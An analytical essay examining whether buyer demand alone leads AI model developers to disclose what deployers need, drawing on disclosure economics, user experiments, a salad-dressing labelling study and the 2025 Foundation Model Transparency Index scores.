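# Does market demand make AI model developers tell deployers what they need to know?

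## What deployers need to know, and why a market might supply it

Few organisations that use artificial intelligence train their own models. A developer trains a model, then releases it or sells access to it. Other organisations, the deployers, use the model in their own work or build it into a product. This saves money, because training a capable model takes data, computing power and staff that most firms lack. But deployers must answer for what the model does while knowing less about it than the developer, which chose the training data and ran the tests. They get an interface, a price and whatever documents the developer chose to write.

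A medical clinic might buy software that listens to consultations, transcribes them and drafts entries for patients' records. A small company sells the software, but the model inside it comes from a large developer the clinic has never dealt with. The small company and the clinic are both deployers. A doctor who signs the notes relies on information that the developer may or may not give the company, and that the company must then pass to the clinic. Upstream disclosure is information that passes from developer to deployer, in public or in private.

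### Five kinds of information

The clinic needs plain instructions for use that state which languages the model handles, how far the microphone can be from the patient, and which jobs the developer built it for and which it advises against. The clinic also needs test results detailed enough to show who was speaking and in what conditions, because a score on clear studio English is a rather poor guide to how the model will perform in a busy consulting room in Glasgow.

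Deployers also need to know a model's failure modes, the kinds of error it makes. Suppose the model sometimes drops a negation, so that "no chest pain" enters the record as "chest pain". The clinic needs to know both that this happens and how often, because the right precaution depends on the rate. If it happens in one note in 50, a clinic that writes 200 notes a day would get four faulty notes daily and would need somebody to check notes against recordings. If it happens in one in 50,000, the clinic would get one faulty note about every 250 working days, and a doctor's ordinary read-through might be enough.

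Deployers need to know about training data for several reasons. A speech model trained on few speakers with a certain accent will probably do badly with that accent. If the training data included the test questions, the model's scores will overstate its ability. And if the developer used recordings or text that belonged to someone else, the deployer may want to know before the matter reaches court. Finally, deployers need to know when a model changes. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can replace it overnight, leaving the deployer with test results for a model it no longer uses.

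Developers often put much of this in a model card, a document published with a model to describe its uses, training, test results and limitations.

Deployers say they want these things. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 86 more who build software on models that others trained. Of those surveyed, 96 per cent rated checking the model's original training data as very or extremely important, and 87 per cent said the same of its reliability. Respondents rated poor documentation and staff shortages as the biggest obstacles to preventing failures, each at 4.26 out of 5. One interviewee complained that public benchmarks often have little to do with a project's task and field.

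The interviews give less reason to rely on demand. Only five of the 16 practitioners described studying information about a model for signs of risk, and three described examining the datasets. Eight relied on the supplying companies to have taken precautions. One of them said of choosing Meta's models that "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Interview counts are a rough measure, since people forget to mention things they do, and few of these practitioners worked on safety-critical systems. Still, a developer loses business by withholding a fact only when a buyer looks for it and goes elsewhere because it's missing, and a buyer can tick "extremely important" on a survey without doing either.

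Complaints that developers file while working are harder to dismiss as good intentions. In *From Release to Adoption*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) examined 8,373 issue reports from 31 open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, where projects keep public lists of bugs and requests. Of these reports, 840 concerned the reuse of a model from outside the project. Documentation was one of seven categories of problem, along with others such as performance, hardware limits and the surrounding software. Reports about reused models took significantly longer to resolve than the rest. Better information would not have solved every problem, since one project wanted to replace a language model because it ran too slowly.

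Neither developers nor deployers can answer some questions about a model. In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) listed 50 things that programmers need to know when they change the prompts their software sends to a model. They compared the list with 72 research and commercial tools and found that 16 needs, including four of the most important, went unmet. The study assessed tools, so it does not measure what model developers disclose. But the researchers add that a few of these needs may never go away, because the same prompt can produce different outputs from one run to the next. So even a candid developer could not tell a deployer exactly what the model will do.

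### The claim and its defenders

The claim under test is that buyers' demand alone is enough to get deployers adequate information. "Adequate" means enough information to choose between models, test the chosen one for the job, and guard against the failures that remain. Deployers can have this without knowing everything about a model. For example, a clinic doesn't need a list of every recording in a training set if a one-page summary shows which accents are scarce.

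"Alone" means that no statute, actual or threatened lawsuit, or public pledge makes the developer disclose. Ordinary fraud law still applies, because the economic argument assumes that sellers may withhold information but cannot lie.

Markets can reassure buyers in several ways besides disclosure by the seller. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews them: brands, warranties, licences, the buyer's own experience, and independent raters. John Moody published bond ratings in 1909 though no law required them, and the magazine that became *Consumer Reports* began in 1936 with reports on milk, breakfast cereal, soap and stockings. A defender of the market can therefore accept that some developers won't disclose their models' faults, since someone else could measure those faults and sell the results.

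The substitutes have gaps. Dranove and Jin point out that a driver whose brakes wear out early often cannot tell whether the car was defective. Similarly, a clinic that finds the wrong drug in a note often cannot tell whether the error came from the model, the microphone or the product company's code. Warranties tend to cover complete breakdowns but not smaller differences in quality. A buyer can also collect on an indemnity, a seller's contractual promise to cover the buyer's losses from a stated kind of legal claim, without learning anything about the problem.

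Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued independently in 1981 that sellers with private knowledge of their products have strong reasons to reveal it, as long as they can prove what they say at negligible cost. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, set out to find the limits of that argument. They summarise its policy conclusion as being that, without disclosure costs, "regulatory policies that mandate product quality disclosure are, at best, redundant". On this view, a government can still help by supplying what they call "low-cost and credible mechanisms" for disclosure, such as a standard test open to any developer, but it need not make the test compulsory.

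The nearest counterpart in AI policy is the current, largely voluntary arrangement for managing risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. It adds that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not endorse leaving matters to buyers. The voluntary arrangement does not test the economists' claim, because a company may publish to please a customer, to keep a pledge, or to head off a statute. The 1981 argument also makes a stronger claim than the case for voluntary disclosure, and one that is easier to check. Someone can favour voluntary disclosure while doubting that markets reveal much, for instance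 because they worry that early rules would fix the wrong practices in place.

### How silence unravels

In a simple model, many sellers each have a product whose quality is a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. Each seller knows its own number, but buyers don't. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A seller can prove its number for free or keep quiet, but it cannot forge the proof.

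If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay 50. A seller at 80 loses 30 by staying silent, so it shows its proof, as does every other seller above 50. Buyers then infer that the remaining silent sellers are between 0 and 50, and pay them 25. Sellers between 25 and 50, who gained from silence when buyers paid 50, now do better by showing their proof too. This process, which economists call unraveling, lowers the price for silent sellers to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until only a seller at 0 has nothing to gain by showing its proof.

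One line of algebra gives the same result. If every seller below some threshold t keeps quiet, each gets the group's average, t/2. A seller right at the threshold could get t by showing proof, so it will keep quiet only if t = t/2, which holds only when t is zero.

This argument requires only that buyers assume the worst about a seller that discloses nothing. It works even if sellers don't value honesty and buyers don't send questionnaires. In the clinic's case, the product company would assume that a developer with no published error rate has a very high one, so every developer with a lower rate would quickly publish it.

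### Where the chain stops

Small changes to the set-up stop the chain partway.

Suppose first that proof costs 10, for testing, writing and checking. A seller at the threshold t gets t − 10 by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent. Setting the two equal gives t = 20, and in general the threshold is twice the cost. Everyone below 20 stays silent, and buyers pay them 10 each. That price is right for the group on average, but buyers cannot tell a 19 from a 2, and for a clinic that difference could decide whether to use the product. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody discloses.

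If proof is again free but half of the sellers never ran the test, an informed seller with a low number can hide among them, and buyers cannot treat silence as an admission. Ronald Dye worked out this case in 1985. The silent sellers are the uninformed ones, whose average is 50, and the informed ones below a threshold t, whose average is t/2. Weighted by the size of each group, the price paid to a silent seller is (50 + t²/200) / (1 + t/100). At the threshold this price must equal t, which gives t² + 200t = 10,000, so t is about 41. Even if only one seller in ten lacked evidence, informed sellers below about 24 would keep quiet.

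Dye's case seems to fit AI well. A deployer usually cannot tell whether a developer withheld an embarrassing figure for how often its model drops a negation or never measured it. The arithmetic assumes a fixed split between informed and uninformed sellers, but a real developer can partly choose its group because it can decline to run the test.

Buyers' mistakes can also keep sellers silent. Suppose every seller can prove its product's value for free, but half of the buyers assume a silent seller is average and pay it 50. The other half reason correctly and pay t/2, where t is the value below which sellers stay silent. A seller equally likely to meet either kind of buyer expects 25 + t/4 from silence, which equals t at about 33. The silent sellers' products are then worth about 17 on average, and the trusting buyers are fooled into paying 50 for them.

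The table lists these cases, with one row for all three troubles at once and another for when outsiders also read the disclosure.

| Change to the market | Informed sellers who stay silent | What silence fetches | Average quality of those sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | only those at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proof costs 10 | below 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Half of sellers have no evidence | below about 41 | about 41 | about 21 |
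| Half of buyers treat silence as average | below about 33 | about 33 | about 17 |
| All three together | below about 56 | about 46 | about 28 |
| Proof costs 10 and outside readers cost the seller another 10 | below 40 | 20 | 20 |

If we assume all three problems at once, some sellers of above-average quality disclose nothing. Counting the sellers that have nothing to show, about 78 per cent of the market stays silent. None of the three assumptions is far-fetched on its own.

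Real disclosures reach rivals and plaintiffs, the outside readers in the last row, while in the textbook market only buyers read what a seller reveals. A developer that tells customers about one dropped negation in every 50 notes creates a dated written record that it knew about the problem. If the expected loss from these outside readers is the same for every seller, it acts like any other cost and raises the threshold from 20 to 40. If the best sellers expect to lose the most, buyers can no longer take silence as a sign of poor quality.

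Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability in its AI model and can warn the people who would defend against it. A competitor takes the same warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead, and may speed up its own research. Laboratories with a large lead have more to lose if competitors speed up, so they warn less often.

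An example with invented numbers shows how Ding's formulas work. Suppose 60 per cent of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the competitor finds a chase worthwhile once the chance of facing an advanced one reaches a half. A warning is worth 2 to the laboratory that gives it. Preparing the warning costs anything from 0 to 5, each amount equally likely, and an advanced laboratory loses 2 if it is chased, while a less advanced one loses 1. In equilibrium the competitor gives chase after half of all warnings. An advanced laboratory therefore expects to lose 1 to the chase and warns only if preparation costs less than 1, which happens 20 per cent of the time. A less advanced one expects to lose 0.5 and warns 30 per cent of the time. Half of the warnings then come from advanced laboratories, so the competitor is indifferent between chasing and not chasing. Among the laboratories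 that hold evidence and keep quiet, about 63 per cent are advanced, compared with 60 per cent at the start, so silence makes it slightly more likely that a laboratory with evidence is advanced.

The model concerns warnings about danger, and it applies here only to facts that reveal technical progress, which advice on where to put the microphone does not. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel to the public one can sharply reduce the chase that each public warning provokes. A private contract with a confidentiality clause gives developers and deployers a similar channel. Such a contract would suit a hospital chain with lawyers better than a clinic with six doctors.

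All of these breaks involve a cost, a gap in evidence, a careless buyer or an unwelcome reader, but Hotz and Xiao show that the chain can fail even when proof is free and perfect. In their model, two sellers differ in style as well as quality, and buyers differ in how much they care about each. Showing buyers that a product is good can make them more willing to switch sellers over a small difference in price, so both sellers cut prices and earn less. For certain mixes of buyers, a high-quality seller does better if buyers don't learn its quality. The result depends on that particular pattern of tastes, and the model doesn't show how often it occurs.

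If the market already reveals the quality of all but the worst sellers, only the worst should oppose a disclosure law. Yet American car dealers lobbied successfully in 1976 against compulsory inspection and disclosure for used cars, and the National Restaurant Association fought a 1998 requirement that restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. The cost of compliance may explain some of this opposition, and the restaurateurs complained that the grades depended on inspectors' subjective decisions. The restaurant industry's opposition is still odd, because the better restaurants should already have been posting their grades.

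These models fit some of the five kinds of information better than others. Instructions for use cost little to write and reveal nothing embarrassing, and customers who misuse a model get angry at its developer, so even a weak seller has reason to supply instructions. Scores on well-known tests come close to the textbook case, since buyers can assume that a serious developer ran the tests and can wonder why a score is missing. Failure rates are much closer to Dye's case, and plaintiffs would read them too. A description of training data can be expensive to compile, and it interests rivals and lawyers at least as much as customers.

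The theory of unraveling hardly applies to notice of changes, because it concerns facts that a seller can prove at the time of sale. A developer cannot prove today how it will change its model later, so the buyer has to bargain for a promise. If the theory is a good guide, developers will probably share instructions and flattering scores fairly freely, and the other facts much less so.

### Do buyers distrust silence?

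An experiment can test how buyers interpret silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender has private information and may share or withhold it. A receiver then has to act, with or without the information. The experimenters also asked what senders expected receivers to do and what receivers believed.

Senders passed on favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on what that sender expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of a sender who kept quiet, at least when they did not get repeated feedback, so senders benefited from withholding unfavourable information.

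This is evidence that some buyers are trusting, as the arithmetic assumes, but not that half of them are. If only one buyer in ten treated silence as average, only sellers below about 9 would stay quiet, instead of all those below 33, and voluntary disclosure would work fairly well. Feedback also matters for deployers. A company that picks a model once a year and never learns its true error rate resembles a player without feedback. A large buyer that tests every candidate on its own recordings can learn far more easily how good the models of silent sellers usually are. A column on the economics site VoxEU argues that policymakers should "help customers to understand the sound of silence", which would keep disclosure voluntary and try to correct how buyers interpret its absence.

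Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, studied the question using AI systems with hidden defects. They recruited 330 people online and asked each to make 30 decisions about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and each right answer paid 30 coins. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time, and bad ones, which economists call lemons after the slang for faulty used cars, were right 15 per cent of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

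Each system had an accuracy score from testing and a rating for the quality of its data. All good systems scored well on both. Every lemon had poor data, but a third of the lemons had a high accuracy score. Some participants saw neither, some saw only the accuracy score, and one group of 30, facing nine lemons, saw both.

The accuracy score is like a test result that a developer might choose to publish, in that it is true and useful but leaves a lot out. With six lemons in the pool, four good systems and two bad ones had high scores. Handing over a decision had an expected loss of 3 coins compared with answering alone, and picking a high scorer turned that into an expected gain of 3. With nine lemons, only one in four high scorers was good.

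Participants who saw the scores delegated about as many decisions as those who saw no disclosure, but they chose better systems. Over each set of ten decisions, they earned about 36 coins more when three systems were lemons and about 24 more when six were. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. Those who saw both facts earned about 91 coins more than those who saw neither. Without any disclosure, participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Seeing right and wrong answers over 30 rounds barely improved their guesses.

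This partly supports the market claim, since buyers can use even an incomplete fact. But people in the full-disclosure group handed over only 57.7 per cent of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right nine times in ten and Erlei and colleagues had expected people to be right about 55 per cent of the time unaided. Handing over so few decisions cost them 147 coins each on average. Overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, or distrust that no label could remove may explain this. In the unraveling theory, a seller that proves its quality receives the full value of that quality, but here the reward for disclosure was smaller because people often didn't use a system they could tell was excellent.

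The experiment cannot show whether developers would disclose. Erlei and colleagues decided what each group would see, so no seller chose whether to disclose anything, and prices were fixed. The buyers were individuals playing for small sums, not organisations with purchasing departments. Drawing on earlier economic work, the researchers expect that developers can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks.

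### Salad dressing before and after compulsory labels

Experiments leave out brands, shopping habits and real competitors. The American salad dressing market had all three. Manufacturers could choose whether to put nutrition labels on their products until rules under the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required them on most foods. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared salad dressing labels and supermarket scanner records from before and after the change.

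Before the law, every low-fat dressing already had a label, and most of the higher-fat dressings did not. This is how unraveling should begin, with the sellers of the most attractive products disclosing voluntarily. But the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat, so the unraveling was incomplete. Had it continued, sellers of the less fatty ones would also have added labels, to keep buyers from assuming their dressings were as fatty as the worst.

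Once labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly. Shoppers who had already assumed the worst of an unlabelled bottle would have learned nothing from a label that confirmed it. So at least some shoppers had not assumed the worst, much like the receivers Jin and colleagues observed years later. Mathios still calls voluntary unraveling "an important market mechanism", and the evidence supports that as well. Producers labelled low-fat dressings before any law required it, although shoppers still couldn't tell a fatty dressing from a very fatty one.

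Salad dressing is also close to the easiest case for disclosure. Fat is a single quantity, a label is cheap to print, and competing bottles stand side by side on a shelf. A speech model's failure rate, by contrast, depends on the test, the speakers and the room, and perhaps nobody outside the developer has measured it. Dranove and Jin, whose review concentrates on health care, education and finance, report that unraveling often does not occur in practice. This suggests that unraveling would stop earlier for AI models than it did for salad dressing.

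However, many deployers are businesses with a good deal of money at stake, and they can question a supplier before they sign, whereas a shopper could judge only by the bottle. How much this helps depends on whether deployers ask, and on whether the developer needs any one customer badly enough to answer.

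## Thirteen developers scored on what they make public

If demand from buyers makes developers disclose facts, many of those facts should appear in what developers publish. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other American universities have reviewed these disclosures three times since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each large developer out of 100 on what it makes public about its flagship model. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products build on.) The researchers did not study buyers, so the index cannot show directly why a developer published or withheld a fact. But if deployers' demand matters, developers that sell mainly to businesses should score higher than the rest.

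### How the researchers score a developer

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, each worth one point. To earn the point for training data size, a developer must give a number. For another point, it must list every language that makes up at least 1 per cent of the training text, with its share. In the latest edition, 34 indicators concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it.

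The scoring weights every item equally, so a developer gains as much by publishing how much water it used to train a model as by publishing the results of its risk tests. A clinic choosing transcription software would want the test results but would have little use for the water figure. A company can therefore earn a high score for openness without telling deployers what they need.

The latest scores come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). In the spring of 2025 the team asked 23 companies to file a report answering every question about one model, and seven agreed. The team wrote reports for six more companies that it thought too important to leave out, searching websites, technical papers and regulatory filings with some help from an AI agent. Two members then scored all 13 reports separately. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions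 and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company saw its draft scores and had a week to respond, and many exchanges continued by email and in calls. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average during this stage, mostly because companies clarified or added to their answers, so a gap of three or four points between two companies means little.

### Why the average rose and then fell

Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023. The site still lists this December 2025 edition as its newest. The scores cover models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

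Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information on ten companies. Six months later they kept the same 100 questions but asked companies to file reports, and 14 did. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that the average company published new information on 16.6 of the questions through this process, which added 14.2 points to the average score. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, raised its score from 25 to 75 for the same model and released that model's first model card as part of the process.

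AI21's jump is hard to reconcile with two of the reasons economists give for companies not disclosing information, that disclosure is too expensive and that the company lacks the evidence. If either had been true of AI21, it could not have answered so many more questions within months. It presumably had most of the facts already. Customers may have contributed to the disclosure, since some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about the transparency of their products. Still, AI21 had been selling the model without a public model card until a group of academics sent it a questionnaire and announced that they would publish the scores.

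Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the university's announcement of the latest results, reports the fall to about 40 and notes that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, nine stayed the same, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Several became harder to meet. In 2024 a developer could earn a point for a loose description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier. Developers now have to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and they can earn some points by explaining that a contract forbids them to answer.

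The number of companies filing reports also fell, from 14 to seven, and the list of companies changed. The table gives the scores for the two years. "Both" means the developer offers a consumer app and sells access to its model.

| Developer | Sells to | Filed its own 2025 report | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | businesses | yes | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | businesses | yes | 56 | 72 |
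| AI21 Labs | businesses | yes | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | both | no | 51 | 46 |
| Google | both | yes | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | businesses | yes | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | both | yes | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | both | no | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | consumers | yes | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | both | no | not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | both | no | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | consumers | no | not scored | 14 |
| xAI | both | no | not scored | 14 |

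(Wan and colleagues also print 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only 46 and 31 fit their published average.)

The nine companies that appear in both years fell from an average of about 55 to about 49. The five that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5. So roughly two-thirds of the 17-point drop comes from scoring different companies. The other six points reflect both harder questions and real withdrawals of information, and nobody can cleanly separate the two. Mistral, for instance, fell from 55 to 18 partly because it switched its flagship from a model anyone could download to one it keeps on its own servers. It also stopped filing its own report.

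Some developers clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments) but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing supplier, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Amazon's change matters most to deployers. In 2024 it said publicly that it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to migrate. In 2025 it said that it does not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for their successors, the Nova models, though its cloud service does label each model with its life-cycle stage.

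### From terms of use to test contamination

The overall averages hide large differences between kinds of fact.

| What the developer makes public | Developers, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| How it labels versions and retires old ones | 7 at most |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
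| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Measurements of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Names of the suppliers it licenses data from | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The researchers also average the scores within groups of related indicators. Developers score highest, at 75 per cent, on downstream mitigations, a group that covers advice on responsible use and tools that help deployers protect their products against attack. They average 31 per cent for disclosing how they acquired their training data and 15 per cent for disclosing its properties, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects. Eight of the 13 score zero on data properties.

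This is close to what one would expect from the theory of unraveling. Developers share instructions and favorable test scores, but mostly withhold results that might interest a plaintiff or a rival. Wan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that developers publish capability results for commercial reasons and withhold risk results partly because publishing them could invite lawsuits.

Buyer demand may not explain even the disclosures at the top of the table. Terms of use set out who is liable for what, and Wan and colleagues point out that publishing them helps a developer defend itself in court. They also note that usage policies match what regulators expect. Change logs are better evidence of demand, because they help customers keep up with frequent updates and bring the developer no obvious legal advantage. But a change log covers changes that have already happened. A deployer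 that wants to plan its own testing also needs to know how long the old version will stay available, and at least six of the 13 developers, including Amazon, publish no protocol with that information.

The bottom row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the market claim. Overlap inflates test scores, so the developer with the least overlap should want to prove it, and the developer with the next least should follow. Yet none of the 13 has done so. Perhaps most have never measured the overlap, or have measured it and dislike the result, or perhaps too few buyers know to ask. A deployer that does care about overlap cannot switch to a more candid developer among the 13.

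None of the 100 questions covers the rate at which a model makes a particular error in a particular job, which is what the clinic most needs to know. Risk results come closest, because in the 2025 edition "risks" also covers limitations. IBM's results are about as good as any. It publishes a score between 0 and 1 for each of seven harms, including 0.85 for discrimination and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher is better. These scores would help a company compare chatbots, but a clinic couldn't use them to estimate how often a model will drop a "no". They are also for Granite 3.0, whereas the index lists Granite 3.3 as the model it scored. The two versions may well behave alike, but a careful deployer would have to check.

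### Do business customers make developers more open?

The best support for the market claim is that business sellers score higher on average than other developers. Wan and colleagues sort developers by what they offer. Hybrids have both a consumer app in Google's app store and their own paid interface for programmers, business sellers have only the interface, and consumer companies have only the app. The four business sellers average 68 on the final scores, the seven hybrids 30 and the two consumer companies 22.5. The three highest scorers in the index are all business sellers.

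Wan and colleagues sensibly suggest that this is because a company that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it may want assurances about training data, test results and safeguards before it buys. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday has little use for a list of training datasets.

Chance does not explain the gap very well, even though the sample is only 11 companies. If the label "business seller" were assigned at random to four of the 11 business and hybrid developers, only three of the 330 possible assignments would give those four an average of 68 or more. But the real label was not assigned at random, and the companies that have it also differ from the rest in other ways.

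One of them is effort. All four business sellers filed their own reports, but only two of the seven hybrids did. Companies that filed scored about twice as high as those that did not, because a filer can publish facts that no outsider could find. If we compare only companies that filed, the gap between business sellers and hybrids falls from 38 points to 30, with the two hybrids, Google and OpenAI, averaging a score of 38. Filing therefore explains some of the difference but probably not most of it, although a comparison of four companies with two is weak evidence.

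Selection may also have skewed the comparison, because the researchers scored hybrids that had refused to file but no business seller that had refused. At least one company refused on the ground that this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that focus on enterprise customers. If the researchers had scored one such company anyway and it had received 25 points, the average for companies that did not file, the business average would have dropped from 68 to about 59. The pattern would still hold with one such company added, but it would look much weaker with four or five.

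Which facts the business sellers disclosed matters more. Their lead is widest on the ingredients of the model, where they earn about five times as many points as the others. Some of those points are for facts a deployer would want, such as where the data came from, but many are not. Writer, which had the second-highest score, published how much energy and water it used in training, but neither Writer nor Amazon published risk results when it released its model. Two of the four business sellers did, as did two of the seven hybrids, Anthropic and OpenAI. AI21 and Amazon scored zero on the properties of the training data. If customers' questions were driving disclosure, the business sellers' lead would probably be widest on the facts that customers can use.

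Another explanation is that the most open developers have less to lose from disclosure. IBM said its model cost about 10 million dollars, and Writer said 7 to 8 million. These are modest sums in this industry, and Wan and colleagues observe that the models thought to have used the most computing power come from the developers that reveal least about it. Google told them that exact figures for computing power could help competitors work out its approach. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information was proprietary. In Ding's model, too, laboratories with a large lead have more to lose from being open. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to say little about data. Developers face these risks whoever their customers are, and the risks may be smaller for IBM and Writer.

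The hybrids' scores are a further difficulty for the market claim. Every hybrid in the index sells programmers access to its model, so all of them have deployers as customers. A company making transcription software can buy from OpenAI as easily as from IBM. If deployers' demand were enough on its own, it should work on OpenAI and the other hybrids too, but the hybrids average 30. Deployers plausibly have less influence over a developer with a large consumer business, but that would mean demand works only where deployers make up most of a developer's business, and Amazon's 39 suggests that it doesn't reliably work even there.

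### What IBM disclosed, and whether it paid

IBM scored 95 out of 100, and its transparency report shows how much a developer can reveal if it chooses to. In the report, IBM names the largest public datasets it used and the four suppliers that license data to it. It estimates that about 80 per cent of its training documents, excluding computer code, were in English, 2.3 per cent in French and 0.19 per cent in Arabic. By subject, finance and business made up about 40 per cent and health 6 per cent. IBM also describes eight filtering steps and names an outside auditor with access to the data.

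A bank in Lyon would learn from this that the model was trained on plenty of text about finance and relatively little in French, and could plan its tests accordingly. But IBM earned many of the points more easily. It earned two by stating that it does not train on customers' prompts, and three more by stating that it acquired no new data written by people, so the questions about those people's instructions and pay did not apply. It earned another even though a contract prevented it from describing what it pays one supplier. Customers benefit from knowing that IBM does not train on their prompts, but IBM gave up much less by making these disclosures than it would by listing known faults.

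The scorers judge whether an answer meets the definition, but they can't inspect a private training set to see whether the answer is right. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, an article on the company's website, describes working with one outside firm to collect additional safety data and with another to get more varied examples from people. This seems to conflict with the statement that IBM acquired no new human data. The two accounts may both be accurate, because the article covers the whole Granite family and some of the examples went into small add-ons to the models, but a deployer would need to ask IBM to be sure.

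At least one developer, IBM, expects buyers to care about openness and has put work into its documents for that reason. One of its researchers describes the pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made", and its product page *Granite trust, safety and security* advertises IBM's top ranking in the index.

IBM Research doesn't show that buyers rewarded Granite's openness. It names no customer that chose Granite for that reason and gives no sales figures. The article also mentions that IBM was among the first companies to offer customers an indemnity against copyright claims. If a customer signed up after reading both the list of datasets and the indemnity, nobody could tell which had persuaded it.

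The available evidence from the wider market is not encouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic, which scored 35 and 46, are among the most valuable private companies in history, according to Stanford HAI. Investors' valuations are an indirect measure of customer demand, but they would be hard to explain if business customers were leaving these developers over missing documents. Buyers more likely weigh openness against ability. In the textbook model, a product has a single quality, which the seller either proves or doesn't. But a deployer may prefer IBM's documents and OpenAI's model, and since it can't buy them together, it takes the model. OpenAI then loses little business by withholding information, even though its customers would have liked to know more.

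Five of the largest American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have no incentive to be highly transparent. If so, the companies are responding to the ranking and its press coverage, and only weakly to customers. Wan and colleagues conclude that market forces will probably not improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest. They also think that each company's own priorities explain its transparency better than industry-wide pressure does, since IBM and xAI score so differently in the same market.

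### What developers tell customers in private

A defender of the market can reply that the scores measure the wrong thing, because they count only public information, and upstream disclosure needs to reach only the deployer. If a developer gives a hospital chain error rates under a confidentiality clause, demand has produced the disclosure, but the developer still gets no points for it.

Several developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they are much more open with customers than with the public. The researchers accept that companies selling to businesses give priority to informing clients directly, and report that a number of companies asked them to mark some indicators "not applicable" for this reason. The company that declined to take part in 2025 because it served enterprises may have reasoned the same way. Amazon's customers quite possibly know a good deal more than its 39 points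 suggest.

If private disclosure generally replaced public disclosure, developers that sell to businesses should score lower than the others, because they have the most customers they could tell privately. Three of the four (IBM, Writer and AI21) score far higher, so having business customers did not keep them from publishing the facts. Private disclosure also explains some omissions better than others. A developer that fears rivals or plaintiffs has good reason to share its data sources only under contract. It has less reason to withhold the overlap between its training data and test questions, because publishing a single low percentage would make it look good and reveal little to a competitor.

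The main evidence that developers disclose a lot privately is their own claim that they do. Contracts and the questionnaires that large buyers send to suppliers would show whether this is true, but they are confidential too. It is also unclear whether many deployers ask for this information. Few of the practitioners Gao and colleagues interviewed described looking into a model's risks, and buyers who don't read the public information seem unlikely to negotiate for more.

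Private disclosure, where it happens, helps large buyers most. The small company that makes the clinic's transcription software probably can't insist on seeing error rates, and if it did get them, the confidentiality clause might stop it from sharing them with the clinic. A buyer also can't easily compare ten developers when each shares information only after the buyer signs a confidentiality agreement. Unraveling depends on buyers noticing when one seller withholds what others disclose, and confidentiality makes that difficult for everyone except the few buyers who negotiate with several developers at once.

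Developers increasingly share information privately, according to the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, researchers and campaigners. The report links this trend to voluntary commitments and recent legislation, which suggests that at least some of the information goes to governments rather than customers. So the trend doesn't show that deployers are better informed.

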